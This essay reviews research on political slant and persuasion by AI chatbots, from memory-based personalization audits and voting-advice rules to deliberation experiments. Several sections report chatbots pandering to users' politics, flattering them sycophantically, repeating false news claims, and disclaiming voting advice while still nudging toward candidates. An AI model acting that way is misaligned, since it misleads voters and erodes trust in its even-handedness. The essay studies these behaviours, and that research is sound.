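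Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that by Election Day about 10 per cent of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5 per cent were about elections or voting. Most people wanted facts, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help weighing the options or making a choice. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* quotes a New York Times report from July about voters who photographed their ballots and asked chatbots to help fill them in.

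People rely on chatbots most in the contests they know least about, which makes sense because a voter who has never heard of either candidate for county judge has little else to go on. Deliberative polls also tend to find the largest changes of opinion where people know least.

### What users actually receive

Companies usually test their models with prompts that aren't tied to a particular user. Real users have names, locations and months of earlier conversations, which ChatGPT's memory feature can draw on. CITP therefore ran its audit in people's own accounts. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, it recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races.

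Participants first told the researchers about their politics. The researchers didn't share this with ChatGPT, though it may have had some of the information from earlier conversations. A browser extension then sent ChatGPT the same political questions from each participant's account. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and voting advice. One was worded as if the user cared most about their cost of living and wanted to know whom to vote for.

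ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice. To separate the effect of memory from this variation, the researchers asked every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favors the Democratic side) to +3 (favors the Republican side) without being told which ones were personalized.

Memory-on answers differed more from memory-off answers than memory-off answers differed from each other, by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers also moved toward the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an answer from the 50th percentile of slant to about the 54th.

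The judges found that ChatGPT told users outright how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. They also found no substantial differences in tone or in the sources it used, and CITP concludes that the slant came from what the answers emphasized.

Democrats got answers slightly more favorable to Democrats, and Republicans got answers slightly more favorable to Republicans. The shift is very small, and the results are preliminary, based on AI judges and a modest number of users. Some of the shift may also be harmless. If someone has often asked ChatGPT about the cost of insulin, an answer about the Senate race that dwells on drug prices is more useful to that person, and it may favor the party with the more popular policy on drug prices without any attempt to please them. Still, the shift runs counter to the purpose of a balanced briefing. Anthropic's paired prompts would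 miss it because they compare answers to different requests, not the answers two people get to the same request.

Users can also reveal their politics directly. Fortune (2025) reported that in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of about 16 million chatbot answers during the 2024 election, responses tended to change when users said things like "I am a Democrat". The size of the effect varied between models, all of which are now old. An MIT team studying the same problem in the 2026 election told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias. One member, the political scientist Adam Berinsky, said though that voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

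In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on chatbots, called a Community Forum, with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After deliberating, most participants accepted that chatbots could use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as people were informed. A notice that memory is on would meet that condition only minimally, because users wouldn't learn from it that the chatbot's answers to political questions might lean toward their own views.

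Accuracy is separate from even-handedness, and it can get worse as chatbots become more willing to answer. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, regularly prompts ten leading chatbots with false claims from the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero, while the share of answers that repeated the false claim rose from 18 to 35 per cent. A low refusal rate counts as a merit in Anthropic's test, but it is useful only if the answers are true.

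### Rival rules in the United States and Brazil

Governments have begun to write their own rules, based on very different ideas of the danger. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. It requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

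Much of this resembles what the companies say they want. But the order also names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an ideological dogma. As Axios points out, it defines bias partly by the government's own position on a contested issue. Whether employers should have DEI programs is the kind of question that Anthropic's test treats as having two sides. A model that wrote equally good essays for both sides would pass that test, but a federal buyer could still object to the essay favoring DEI programs. If a committee vetted a deliberative poll's briefing under such a rule, the rule would settle one of the committee's disputes before its members met.

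In March 2026, ahead of that year's elections, Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from giving any voting advice. Some evidence supported such a ban. The Dutch data protection authority had tested popular chatbots before the October 2025 election and found that they recommended two of the 15 parties far too often and rarely recommended parties in the political centre. Its follow-up on the March 2026 municipal elections found that chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones, apparently because they had less information about the local parties.

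Erikson accepts these findings but thinks a ban goes too far. Existing voting guides mostly attract educated people who already follow politics, whereas a chatbot can start from whatever a user knows and cares about. She suggests requiring companies to develop internal policies on voting advice that independent auditors could examine. She also points out that chatbots often say they can't give voting advice and then suggest a party or candidate anyway. This partly conflicts with CITP's finding that ChatGPT made almost no outright recommendations, though CITP may not have counted hints about which candidates to look at.

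The Princeton results suggest that banning chatbots from recommending candidates would miss much of the problem. ChatGPT already declined to recommend anyone in more than 99 per cent of cases, yet its answers still leaned slightly toward the user's party. Judging whether an answer spends too long on drug prices is much harder for a regulator than detecting a sentence that tells someone to vote for a candidate, and a government that made such judgments would have great power over political speech.

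### Can a chatbot be neutral?

In a 2025 position paper, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Jillian Fisher, Ruth Appel and colleagues argue that full political neutrality is neither achievable nor always desirable. People disagree about what neutral means, so there is no agreed baseline for measuring slant. Developers also introduce slants when they choose training data and decide which answers to reward, and users introduce more through how they word their questions. Removing every slant that one group complained about would probably create some that another group noticed.

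Anthropic similarly concedes that the more dimensions of fairness an evaluation includes, the less likely any model is to pass, and that no two essays will match in length, tone, evidence and the placement of every qualification. The company says it chose a middle course between a test that no model could pass and one that would miss subtle bias. Its 98 per cent score therefore depends partly on how strict it made the test.

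Fisher and her colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four concern individual answers. A chatbot can refuse a political question, answer in a way that avoids the dispute, present several reasonable viewpoints, or give its answer and be open about the slant. Others concern the whole system, such as treating different sides consistently and being open about how the developer built it. The last is to have a range of chatbots with different leanings, so that no single one dominates.

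Each approach has a drawback. A chatbot that refuses to answer does not help a voter with an unfamiliar ballot. Presenting several reasonable viewpoints is closest to a balanced briefing, but it reopens the argument over which viewpoints are reasonable. A range of chatbots might produce balance across a country while individual users pick the one that agrees with them, much as the students in Taber and Lodge's study picked arguments from their own side.

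The argument refutes any company's claim that its chatbot is perfectly neutral. It is weaker against the claim that a chatbot treats two sides about equally well, which people can check. Deliberative polls have the same problem, but their organizers can at least say that people who disagree about the issue accepted the briefing. AI companies have started to look for something similar. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was working with the Future of Free Speech, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Collective Intelligence Project on a review of how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. Such a review can examine a model's general behavior, but members of a briefing committee can object to individual sentences before any participant reads them.

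## Experiments with chatbots that were given no side to argue

Audits of slant examine a chatbot's answers but don't show how those answers affect people's opinions. To find out, researchers randomly assign people to talk with a chatbot or not, then compare the groups' views. The results depend heavily on the chatbot's instructions. An unsteered chatbot has no instruction to argue for a side, but the term covers several different setups.

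| Kind of chatbot | Typical instructions |
|---|---|
| Steered | Argue for the proposal, or against it. |
| Unsteered: left alone | Stay on topic and behave naturally. |
| Unsteered: told to be balanced | Present both sides. |
| Unsteered: tied to a balanced source | Answer only from the official voter guide. |

Only the last two resemble a balanced briefing. A chatbot given no instructions may happen to present both sides, but it may also favor one because of how its developer trained it.

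### Chatbots told to persuade

In an experiment published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues, with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. Depending on the model, a conversation moved opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a written message did. If a message shifted opinion by 6 points, a conversation would shift it by about 9. More than a third of the conversations' effect remained a month later. The most persuasive models put the most factual claims into their replies, but the techniques that made models more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate.

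In *Nature* the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues reported on chatbots that argued for candidates before national elections. In the United States in 2024, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters toward her by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland in 2025, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

The experiments on briefings left open whether a conversation with a chatbot can have a larger effect than a static text, and these results show that it can. It's less clear that a balanced chatbot would have the same advantage. A chatbot steered toward one side can use every reply to answer the user's latest objection to that side, whereas a balanced chatbot would answer objections to both. The balanced chatbot might therefore change more minds than a balanced leaflet without moving the average opinion.

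### One experiment with three kinds of chatbot

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025, updated 2026), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues tested steered chatbots, unsteered chatbots and a chatbot told to be balanced. They first measured how models lean by putting survey questions about policy to 43 models and comparing the answers with those of American voters. About half of the models' positions on particular issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3 per cent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. In three model families, the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot had moved the answers to the left.

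The lean was weaker in answers to real users' questions. The researchers took about a thousand political questions that people had asked ChatGPT and put them to five newer models from other companies. A panel of three AI judges rated 64 to 80 per cent of each model's answers as neutral. For every model, the remaining answers were more often liberal than conservative.

For the experiment itself, Aldahoul and colleagues recruited 1,523 Americans and asked each of them about four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic separately, they randomly assigned the participant to one of six conditions:

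- In four conditions, the participant had a three-minute text conversation with a model whose survey answers on that topic were especially conservative or especially liberal. The model had instructions either to argue that side or only to stay on topic and behave naturally.
- In the balanced condition, the participant talked with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had instructions to present both sides.
- In the control condition, there was no conversation.

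Participants then said whether they supported or opposed the proposal. The next table gives odds ratios for choosing the more conservative answer. A ratio above 1 means a shift to the right, and a ratio below 1 means a shift to the left. A ratio of 2.16, for example, would raise someone's chance of choosing the conservative answer from 50 to 68 per cent. The effect on the whole sample is smaller because many people already lean towards one answer.

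| Condition | Odds ratio | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Steered to argue the conservative side | 2.16 | 1.74 to 2.67 |
| Steered to argue the liberal side | 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| Conservative-leaning model left alone | 0.97 | 0.81 to 1.17 |
| Liberal-leaning model left alone | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.19 |
| Told to present both sides | 1.03 | 0.84 to 1.27 |

The first four rows use everyone in the balanced and control conditions as the comparison group and have 95 per cent intervals. The last row compares the balanced condition with the control condition and has a 90 per cent interval, which is standard for testing whether two conditions are equivalent.

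Conversations with steered models shifted attitudes by 10.6 percentage points relative to conversations with unsteered models, which had no detectable effect. For comparison, the paper cites research in which the average campaign advertisement shifted vote choice by 0.8 to 2.3 points, although votes are probably harder to move than opinions on a policy.

### When an effect can be ruled out

An experiment can fail to find an effect because there isn't one or because the experiment is too small to detect it. To tell these apart, researchers can decide in advance on the smallest effect they would consider meaningful, then compare it with the confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects compatible with the data. If the whole interval is closer to zero than that effect, they can rule out an effect of that size. If the interval includes it, they have failed to find a meaningful effect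 but haven't ruled one out.

Aldahoul and colleagues defined a meaningful effect as an odds ratio of 1.25 for each kind of model. For someone evenly torn, that would raise the chance of agreeing with the model's side from 50 to about 56 per cent. Their main test compared conservative-leaning models with liberal-leaning ones. If each kind moved people toward its side by that much, the ratio between them would be 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56. The estimate was 0.98, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.17. Since 1.17 is well below 1.56, the data rule out a meaningful effect by that definition, but not a smaller one.

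The result for the balanced chatbot is less conclusive. The researchers say that a balanced conversation "does not by itself move respondents", but the interval extends to an odds ratio of 1.27, just above the threshold they had set for the other models. For someone evenly torn, the effect could be anywhere from about 4 points toward the liberal answer to about 6 points toward the conservative one. The experiment is best read as finding no effect of a balanced conversation, and any effect on average opinion is probably modest.

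The experiment also can't show whether telling a chatbot to be balanced makes any difference, because the balanced chatbot was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers did not use in any other condition. Testing this would have required using the same model with and without the instruction.

The finding about models left alone has limits too. In the steered conditions, 60 per cent of conversations ended on the model's assigned side, compared with 50 per cent for models left alone, about what chance would produce. The leanings that showed up in survey answers may hardly have come through in conversation. The instructions also suggested that participants ask the chatbot for pros and cons or for a debate. Those who did so with a chatbot left alone were asking for something close to a balanced briefing.

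### Talking aloud about feminism

A British experiment did find an effect with a chatbot that was given no side to argue. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people talk aloud with GPT-4o, a since-retired OpenAI model. Before and after the session, they asked 616 people to rate whether feminism had not gone far enough (0) or had gone too far (10). Conversations lasted about ten minutes on average. People in the control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views, so the researchers could separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of putting one's thoughts into words.

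In two conditions, the model had instructions to support a position and keep to it "if tenable", though not to persuade anyone. In the non-directive condition, the instructions said only that the user was interested in discussing whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, and that the model should keep its replies short and the conversation going. They didn't tell the model to take a side or to be balanced.

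| Condition | People | Average change | Estimated effect compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 164 | −0.22 | |
| Left alone | 164 | −0.54 | −0.37 |
| Told to support "not far enough" | 151 | −1.13 | −0.96 |
| Told to support "too far" | 137 | +0.18 | +0.38 |

Negative numbers are shifts in a pro-feminist direction. The estimates in the last column adjust for starting opinions and apply to someone who began in the middle of the scale. The 95 per cent interval for the non-directive chatbot runs from −0.66 to −0.09, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be very small. The control group also moved a little in the same direction, so more than a third of the raw change in the non-directive condition might have happened without a chatbot.

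The effect was larger for people who disagreed with the chatbot's apparent lean. The researchers estimated that the conversation moved someone who began at 8 about 0.7 points toward "not far enough" and barely moved someone who began at 2. This difference was less clear in one of their alternative analyses.

Frantzi and colleagues infer that GPT-4o leans toward feminism and argued more effectively when its instructions matched that lean. When told to argue that feminism had gone too far, it hedged and changed the subject more often, and it engaged with the reasons of only about a quarter of the users who disagreed. But compared with giving the chatbot no side to argue, the two instructions shifted opinions by similar amounts, 0.59 points in one direction and 0.75 in the other. Steering may simply have worked about equally well both ways, starting from a conversation that was already moving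 people toward feminism.

The shift doesn't prove that the model was slanted, just as a shift after a briefing doesn't prove that its drafters were. GPT-4o introduced new facts or examples in 73 per cent of the non-directive conversations, and some may have given participants good arguments they had never heard. The researchers acknowledge that widely accepted arguments for the "too far" position may be scarcer.

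Sycophancy doesn't easily explain the result. A chatbot that merely agreed with everyone would push supporters and opponents of feminism further apart, not move opponents toward it. The researchers found that sycophancy made people feel better about the conversation and consider it more persuasive, but they found no link with actual changes of opinion. This last finding is weak because their AI judge rated 98 per cent of the non-directive conversations as sycophantic, leaving only about three others for comparison.

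### Why the two experiments disagree

One obvious difference between the studies is their topics. Aldahoul and colleagues asked about specific proposals on subjects that American parties constantly argue about. "Has feminism gone too far?" is much vaguer, and the answer depends on what a person has in mind. Someone thinking about an argument at work may answer differently after discussing unequal pay for ten minutes, without having changed their mind about either. This would be a framing effect, and a question about a particular law would probably be less prone to it.

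The choice of model explains less than it might seem to, because GPT-4o was also one of the liberal-leaning models in the American experiment on gun control and policing. But the researchers pooled its results with those of many other models, so averaging could have hidden an effect specific to GPT-4o.

Voice may matter if people trust a speaking chatbot more or find it harder to ignore. The British conversations were also about three times as long, giving GPT-4o more time to raise new arguments. Neither experiment varied the medium or the length, so they can't show whether voice or length made a difference.

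The experiments may also conflict less than their headline results suggest. A move from 8 to 7 shows up on an 11-point scale but not in a choice between support and oppose, which registers a change only when someone switches sides. Roughly converted, a shift of 0.37 on the feminism scale would move about 5 people in 100 (plausibly 1 to 10) across the midpoint. In the American experiment, the intervals for models given no side to argue allow for a liberal shift of up to about 5 percentage points in someone evenly torn. An effect of one or two percentage points would fit both experiments.

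The main American test could also miss a lean that the models share. It measures whether people who talked with a conservative-leaning model ended up to the right of people who talked with a liberal-leaning one. If both models nudged everyone to the left by the same small amount, the test would show no difference. The separate comparisons in the table above are less precise, so they would detect a large shared effect but could miss a small one.

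Opinions can move in opposite directions without changing the average much. In the British experiment, individual changes of opinion varied much more after the non-directive conversation (a standard deviation of 1.49) than in the control group (0.92). Some people must have moved much further than the average, and others may have moved the opposite way. The American experiment recorded each opinion only once, after any conversation, so we can't tell from it how many individuals changed their minds. People in that experiment did move less when a model argued against their own party, which doesn't match the parallel movement Coppock found with written arguments. But this result contradicted both the researchers' prediction and their pilot study, and they want to see it repeated before relying on it.

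The most likely explanation seems to be a small effect that varies with the topic. If so, a company can't test a chatbot on taxes and assume that it won't change opinions about feminism. We would still know little about chatbots instructed to be balanced, because the British experiment didn't include one.

### Chatbots built to inform voters

Some researchers have built chatbots to inform people, and have studied knowledge as well as opinion. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested one before California's November 2024 referendums. BallotBot ran on a small version of GPT-4o and drew its answers from the state's official voter guide. The guide is itself a kind of balanced briefing, since it contains an impartial analysis of each measure and arguments and rebuttals from supporters and opponents.

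The researchers randomly assigned 1,463 Californians to use either BallotBot or the same guide as a web page. Each participant considered one of three measures: raising the minimum wage, allowing more rent control, or increasing penalties for some drug and theft crimes. Both groups then took a quiz, during which they could still use their assigned source.

BallotBot users did 18 per cent better on detailed questions, whose answers came later in the guide, and took 10 per cent less time to answer them. They did no better on basic questions. They were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer, although one might have expected a chatbot's quick answers to give people a false sense of mastery.

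People who used the chatbot were also more curious than people with the guide. Given the chance to look up something they had said was important to their vote, they spent 80 per cent longer on it, and they were 73 per cent more likely to explore other measures on the ballot. One weakness of the New Haven poll was that many participants seem not to have absorbed the booklet. If a chatbot gets people to look further into balanced material, it may give them a better chance to learn from it.

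The advantage in knowledge did not last. A week later, both groups took another quiz without their sources and scored about the same. BallotBot had helped people find answers, but apparently not remember them. People who had used it more often during the week scored higher, though this may be because they were more interested in the referendums.

Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on whether people said they had voted, or on whether they had voted yes. The estimates for yes votes were imprecise, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect there either. Both groups had access to the same balanced material, so the experiment tests whether a chatbot changes votes more than a web page does. It can't show whether the material itself changed any votes.

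A chatbot tied to a balanced guide may still give one-sided answers. The guide presents the arguments for and against a measure close together, but a BallotBot user who asks only how rent control helps tenants may read only one side, like someone who sends Claude only one of a pair of prompts.

A Stanford team ran a similar experiment during the same election season with an AI voter guide that drew on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan online encyclopedia of American politics. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas took part. Some used the AI guide, and the others used whatever election information they preferred. People who used the guide rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with the other group, they were more likely to say they intended to vote, were less hostile toward the other party, and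 chose candidates who better matched their own policy preferences. This last result fits the earlier results on opposing frames.

The effect on hostility is more surprising. The Dallas participants also came to like the other party more, but they had spent a weekend with its members. If an AI guide can reduce hostility without such contact, meeting opponents may not be essential. But the comparison group's preferred sources may have included partisan news or social media, and the difference could come entirely from those sources making people more hostile. Stanford Impact Labs doesn't give the size of the effect, so it is hard to say how much can be concluded from it.

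In 2025 Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute published randomized trials with 2,858 people in Britain who researched political issues either by talking with a chatbot or by searching the internet. Both groups came to believe more true claims and fewer false ones, and improved by about the same amount. This held across the models and issues the researchers tested, and even when they had told the chatbot to be persuasive or sycophantic.

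If people can learn as many true facts from a chatbot told to persuade them as from an internet search, that is good news about accuracy, but it also means that a rise in their knowledge doesn't show they heard both sides.

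## A direct comparison of chatbot conversations with deliberative polls

An experiment can show that a chatbot changed people's opinions without showing whether the change was for the better. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose judging such changes against those that occur in deliberative polls. They had people discuss proposals from past polls with unsteered chatbots, and checked whether average opinion on each proposal moved as it had in the poll. It tended to, but the polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, which the chatbots did not do.

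### How the experiment worked

The researchers took 65 proposals from four polls by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

| Poll | US participants | Subjects used | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room, 2019 | 523 | Taxes and benefits | 9 |
| Climate and energy, 2021 | 962 | Emission targets and energy sources | 12 |
| Democratic reform, 2022 | 582 | Ranked-choice voting and voting rules | 8 |
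| Meta Community Forum, 2023 | 393 | How chatbots should behave | 36 |

More than half of the proposals are therefore about chatbots, including one on whether a chatbot should use someone's past conversations without telling them. The rest include a wealth tax, faster growth in solar power and photo ID for voters.

The 4,088 participants, all in the United States, came from Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research. Each person used a scale from 0 to 10 to rate the proposals on one of 12 topics, had a text conversation with one of six models, and then rated the proposals again. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. All six now have more capable successors.

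About three-quarters of the participants discussed their assigned topic. The rest, a control group, talked to the same models about travel. The control group mattered most for the proposals about chatbots, because using a chatbot for a few minutes might change someone's opinion of chatbots whatever the conversation was about.

The discussions lasted ten minutes on average. The researchers encouraged people to explore their own views and gave them an editable opening message that asked the chatbot to be a discussion partner. The system prompt's only instruction was to keep the model's name and developer secret, with nothing about balance or persuasion.

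### Similar average shifts

On the political questions, the proposals that had gained the most support in the polls also tended to do better after the chatbot conversations (p = 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce an association this strong about twice in 100 tries). The same was true of the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no clear association on either set (p = 0.46 and 0.26). Among people who had discussed the proposals, Hewitt and colleagues also found the association within each party's supporters and within groups with different starting opinions.

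About 44 per cent of people said that the conversation had changed their views. Individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals, counting moves in either direction. Some of that movement is noise, because people rarely answer the same questions identically twice. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) show how large this noise can be in *Beyond Polarization*, which covers all four countries in the 2023 Meta poll. For every pair of people, they checked whether the one who had rated a proposal higher at first still did so at the end. On a typical question, 34 per cent of pairs had switched order after deliberation, compared with 31 per cent of pairs in the control group, who had only filled in the questionnaire twice.

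This kind of noise can't easily explain the association between the polls and the chatbots, because random errors in two separate studies tend to make a real association look weaker. Hewitt and colleagues reasonably say that the true association is probably stronger than their estimate.

A low p-value doesn't show that the match was close, though. If the 29 political proposals were independent, a p-value of 0.02 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.43, and the shifts after chatbot conversations would predict less than a fifth of the variation in the polls' shifts. But the proposals aren't independent. Three concern ranked-choice voting, in local, state and congressional elections, and five concern expanding different forms of renewable energy. A conversation that makes someone keener on wind power will probably raise their support for several proposals at once, so a few topics could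 account for much of the correlation.

The comparison with the control group is also weaker than the p-values make it look. The control group had only about 85 people per topic, compared with about 255 who discussed the topic, so a real association would have been easier to miss among the controls. A direct test of whether the two associations differed would be more convincing than finding that one was significant and the other wasn't.

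Hewitt and colleagues describe the six models' effects as strikingly similar. The models differed significantly on only one topic, emission targets, and with 12 topics tested, a result that strong would turn up by chance about one time in nine. But each model discussed each topic with only about 43 people, so the experiment could detect only large differences. Participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most of the qualities they were asked about, which included accuracy and enjoyment, but it seems to have affected opinions in much the same way.

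### Equal averages, unequal spread

The chatbots and the polls differed more in their effect on disagreement. The standard deviation of people's answers fell by 0.13 points in the polls, but after the chatbot conversations it rose by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals. The partisan gap narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls (p = 0.02). After the conversations it was 0.03 points wider, not a statistically detectable change (p = 0.71).

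These results can occur even when average shifts are similar. Suppose two Democrats and two Republicans rate a proposal from 0 to 10.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Standard deviation | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8, 7 | 3, 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| After, if both Republicans warm to it | 8, 7 | 5, 4 | 6 | 1.6 | 3 |
| After, if both Democrats grow keener | 10, 9 | 3, 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 7 |
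| After, if one person in each party warms to it | 10, 7 | 5, 2 | 6 | 2.9 | 5 |

The average rises by one point in all three cases, so comparing average shifts would not distinguish them. But disagreement narrows in the first case and widens in the second. In the third, opinions spread out while the partisan gap stays the same, which is closest to what happened after the chatbot conversations.

The evidence is weak both that chatbot discussions widen the spread of opinion and that deliberative polls narrow it. Spread increased significantly among people who discussed the proposals with a chatbot, but not significantly more than in the control group (p = 0.07), so the discussions may not have increased disagreement. The narrowing in the polls may be partly due to the survey itself. Goyal and colleagues report that in the 2023 Meta poll, the variance of opinion (the square of the standard deviation)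 fell by a median of 9.3 per cent among deliberators and 5.8 per cent among controls. In a 2022 Meta poll covering 32 countries, it fell by more among the controls, and deliberators ended up *more* divided on 28 of 71 questions. A narrower spread is therefore not a reliable sign that people have deliberated.

The contrast in the partisan gap is more reliable, although Hewitt and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance. This contrast is consistent with the Dallas results, where the control group's views hardly changed.

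### Why the parties stayed apart

Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason. A chatbot may tell people what they want to hear more often than a stranger from the other party would, and so undo some of the depolarizing effect of the arguments. They say their analysis can't confirm this.

Sycophancy can have such an effect. Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people and reported the main result in their title, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the first experiment compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions of GPT-4o in conversations about gun control. This comparison doesn't show how sycophantic chatbots are by default.

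*AI Pandering* (2026) gives some idea of how chatbots behave by default. It had language models play users with various political views, who never stated their ideology, in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial viewpoint in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. The study did not measure effects on human opinions, however, and an experiment quoted by Human Progress found that flattery does not always polarize people. In that experiment, 1,500 people made decisions in 30 situations from economics and the social sciences. The AI adviser used agreeable language and favored considerations that supported people's initial leanings, but its advice moved them away from those leanings on average. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had predicted otherwise.

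A simpler explanation doesn't involve sycophancy. Coppock found that Democrats and Republicans who read arguments alone usually shift in the same direction by similar amounts, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. The chatbot conversations had much the same result. The polls added a weekend or several online sessions with people from the other party, and something in that experience may have made the more distant party move further. If so, a chatbot that never flattered anyone might still leave the partisan gap unchanged. Sycophancy may also have contributed, and repeating the experiment with some chatbots instructed to challenge the user would test this.

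### From similar shifts to good influence

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the models have "broadly epistemically desirable effects," meaning roughly that they improve what people believe and how they come to believe it. This is a much stronger claim than that two sets of averages are correlated. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, an essay on the project, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt ask readers to grant "one reasonable assumption," that opinions in deliberative polls change mainly because of good influences such as new information, reflection and discussion. The argument also requires that if chatbots produce similar shifts, they probably do so through similarly good influences.

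One reason to use the polls this way is that the alternatives are weak. Kroner Dale and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for leaving its users' opinions unchanged might stop people from changing their minds even when they wanted to. Rewarding a model for moving people toward the right answer would require someone to decide, for example, whether a wealth tax is a good idea. People who disagree about a wealth tax may still agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to think about one. Hewitt and colleagues also argue that poll participants meet opponents and competing experts, learn something, and change their minds mainly because of reasons they accept.

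Evidence for that last claim is mixed. Luskin and colleagues found that small groups don't routinely polarize or give in to their more advantaged members, which rules out some bad explanations for the shifts but doesn't establish a good one. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, tried to find one using a 2009 poll in which 348 people from across the European Union discussed immigration and climate change. Compared with a control group, the participants became more liberal on immigration, greener and more pro-European, and the differences were still there two months later.

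Sanders then tested whether opinions changed most among people who had learned most, had better discussions, started furthest from their group's average, or said that the briefing, the experts, the politicians or other participants had clarified their thinking. By his count, four of 72 possible effects were statistically significant and in the expected direction or close to it, about as many as chance would produce. He concluded that the poll had really changed opinions but that none of these factors explained why. His measures were crude, including a six-point knowledge quiz and people's own ratings of what had helped them, so information may have mattered in ways he couldn't detect. Still, if the organizers' preferred explanation were clearly right, people who had learned more should have shifted more.

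Goyal and colleagues offer some support for the assumption. They used a language model to code 6,232 statements from a 2021 online poll of American students. When a group's members spoke more favorably of a proposal, the group's opinion moved further toward it, and this link was stronger where speakers justified their positions more. But the researchers counted a statement as well justified if it included "examples or anecdotes," a generous standard that a moving personal story would meet. They also warn that people may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then expressed their new views in the discussion, in which case the discussion did not cause the change.

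Even if the polls' influence is good, a chatbot could move people the same way by worse means. If a balanced discussion of offshore wind raised average support by half a point, a chatbot that mentioned only the advantages would probably raise it too. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model might move people in the "right" direction through faulty arguments or by telling only one side. They therefore want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and fair representation of different viewpoints.

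This concession weakens the researchers' description of the benchmark as procedural. The benchmark comes from a procedure, but they measure where opinions ended up. To find out how the chatbots brought people to those opinions, they would have to examine the conversations, for instance by coding the transcripts for how often each side's best arguments appeared.

### A shared pull toward educated opinion

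Deliberative polls and chatbots might also produce similar shifts because both draw people toward what educated people already think, whether or not the arguments justify it. Poll organizers take their proposals from elite debate and invite experts to answer questions. Chatbot developers train their models on text by people who write a lot, then hire other people to judge the answers.

There is some evidence of such a pull in each case. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, a Financial Times analysis based on tens of thousands of survey responses, Burn-Murdoch found that every chatbot he tested nudged people away from the most extreme positions. He called the effect "depolarising and technocratising", and Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* traces the second word to the writer Dan Williams. But a critic in UnHerd (2026) considered his methods questionable at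 best, and his finding is hard to reconcile with the slightly wider spread in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment.

The American judge Richard Posner said he sensed "a power grab by the articulate class" in the movement for deliberative democracy. In *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) looked for consistent leanings in 65 statements on which participants in past deliberative polls had significantly changed their views. Coders who didn't know the hypotheses rated each statement's values, and the researchers compared the ratings with how opinion had moved. They found no general drift to the left or right (a correlation of 0.02), but a weak drift toward cosmopolitan positions, which treat issues as crossing national borders (0.21). This drift was stronger for beliefs about facts (0.43). Signs of a drift toward egalitarian and collectivist views were weaker still. Because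 the study covered so few statements, and only ones on which opinion had moved significantly, it could easily have missed a small bias.

A simple left-wing lean wouldn't explain the match very well. In Dallas, both parties turned against one of the benchmark's proposals, a government bond for every newborn, whereas a chatbot that pushed everyone to the left would have increased support for it. A pull toward expert opinion could fit that result, since public finance experts might well worry about the cost.

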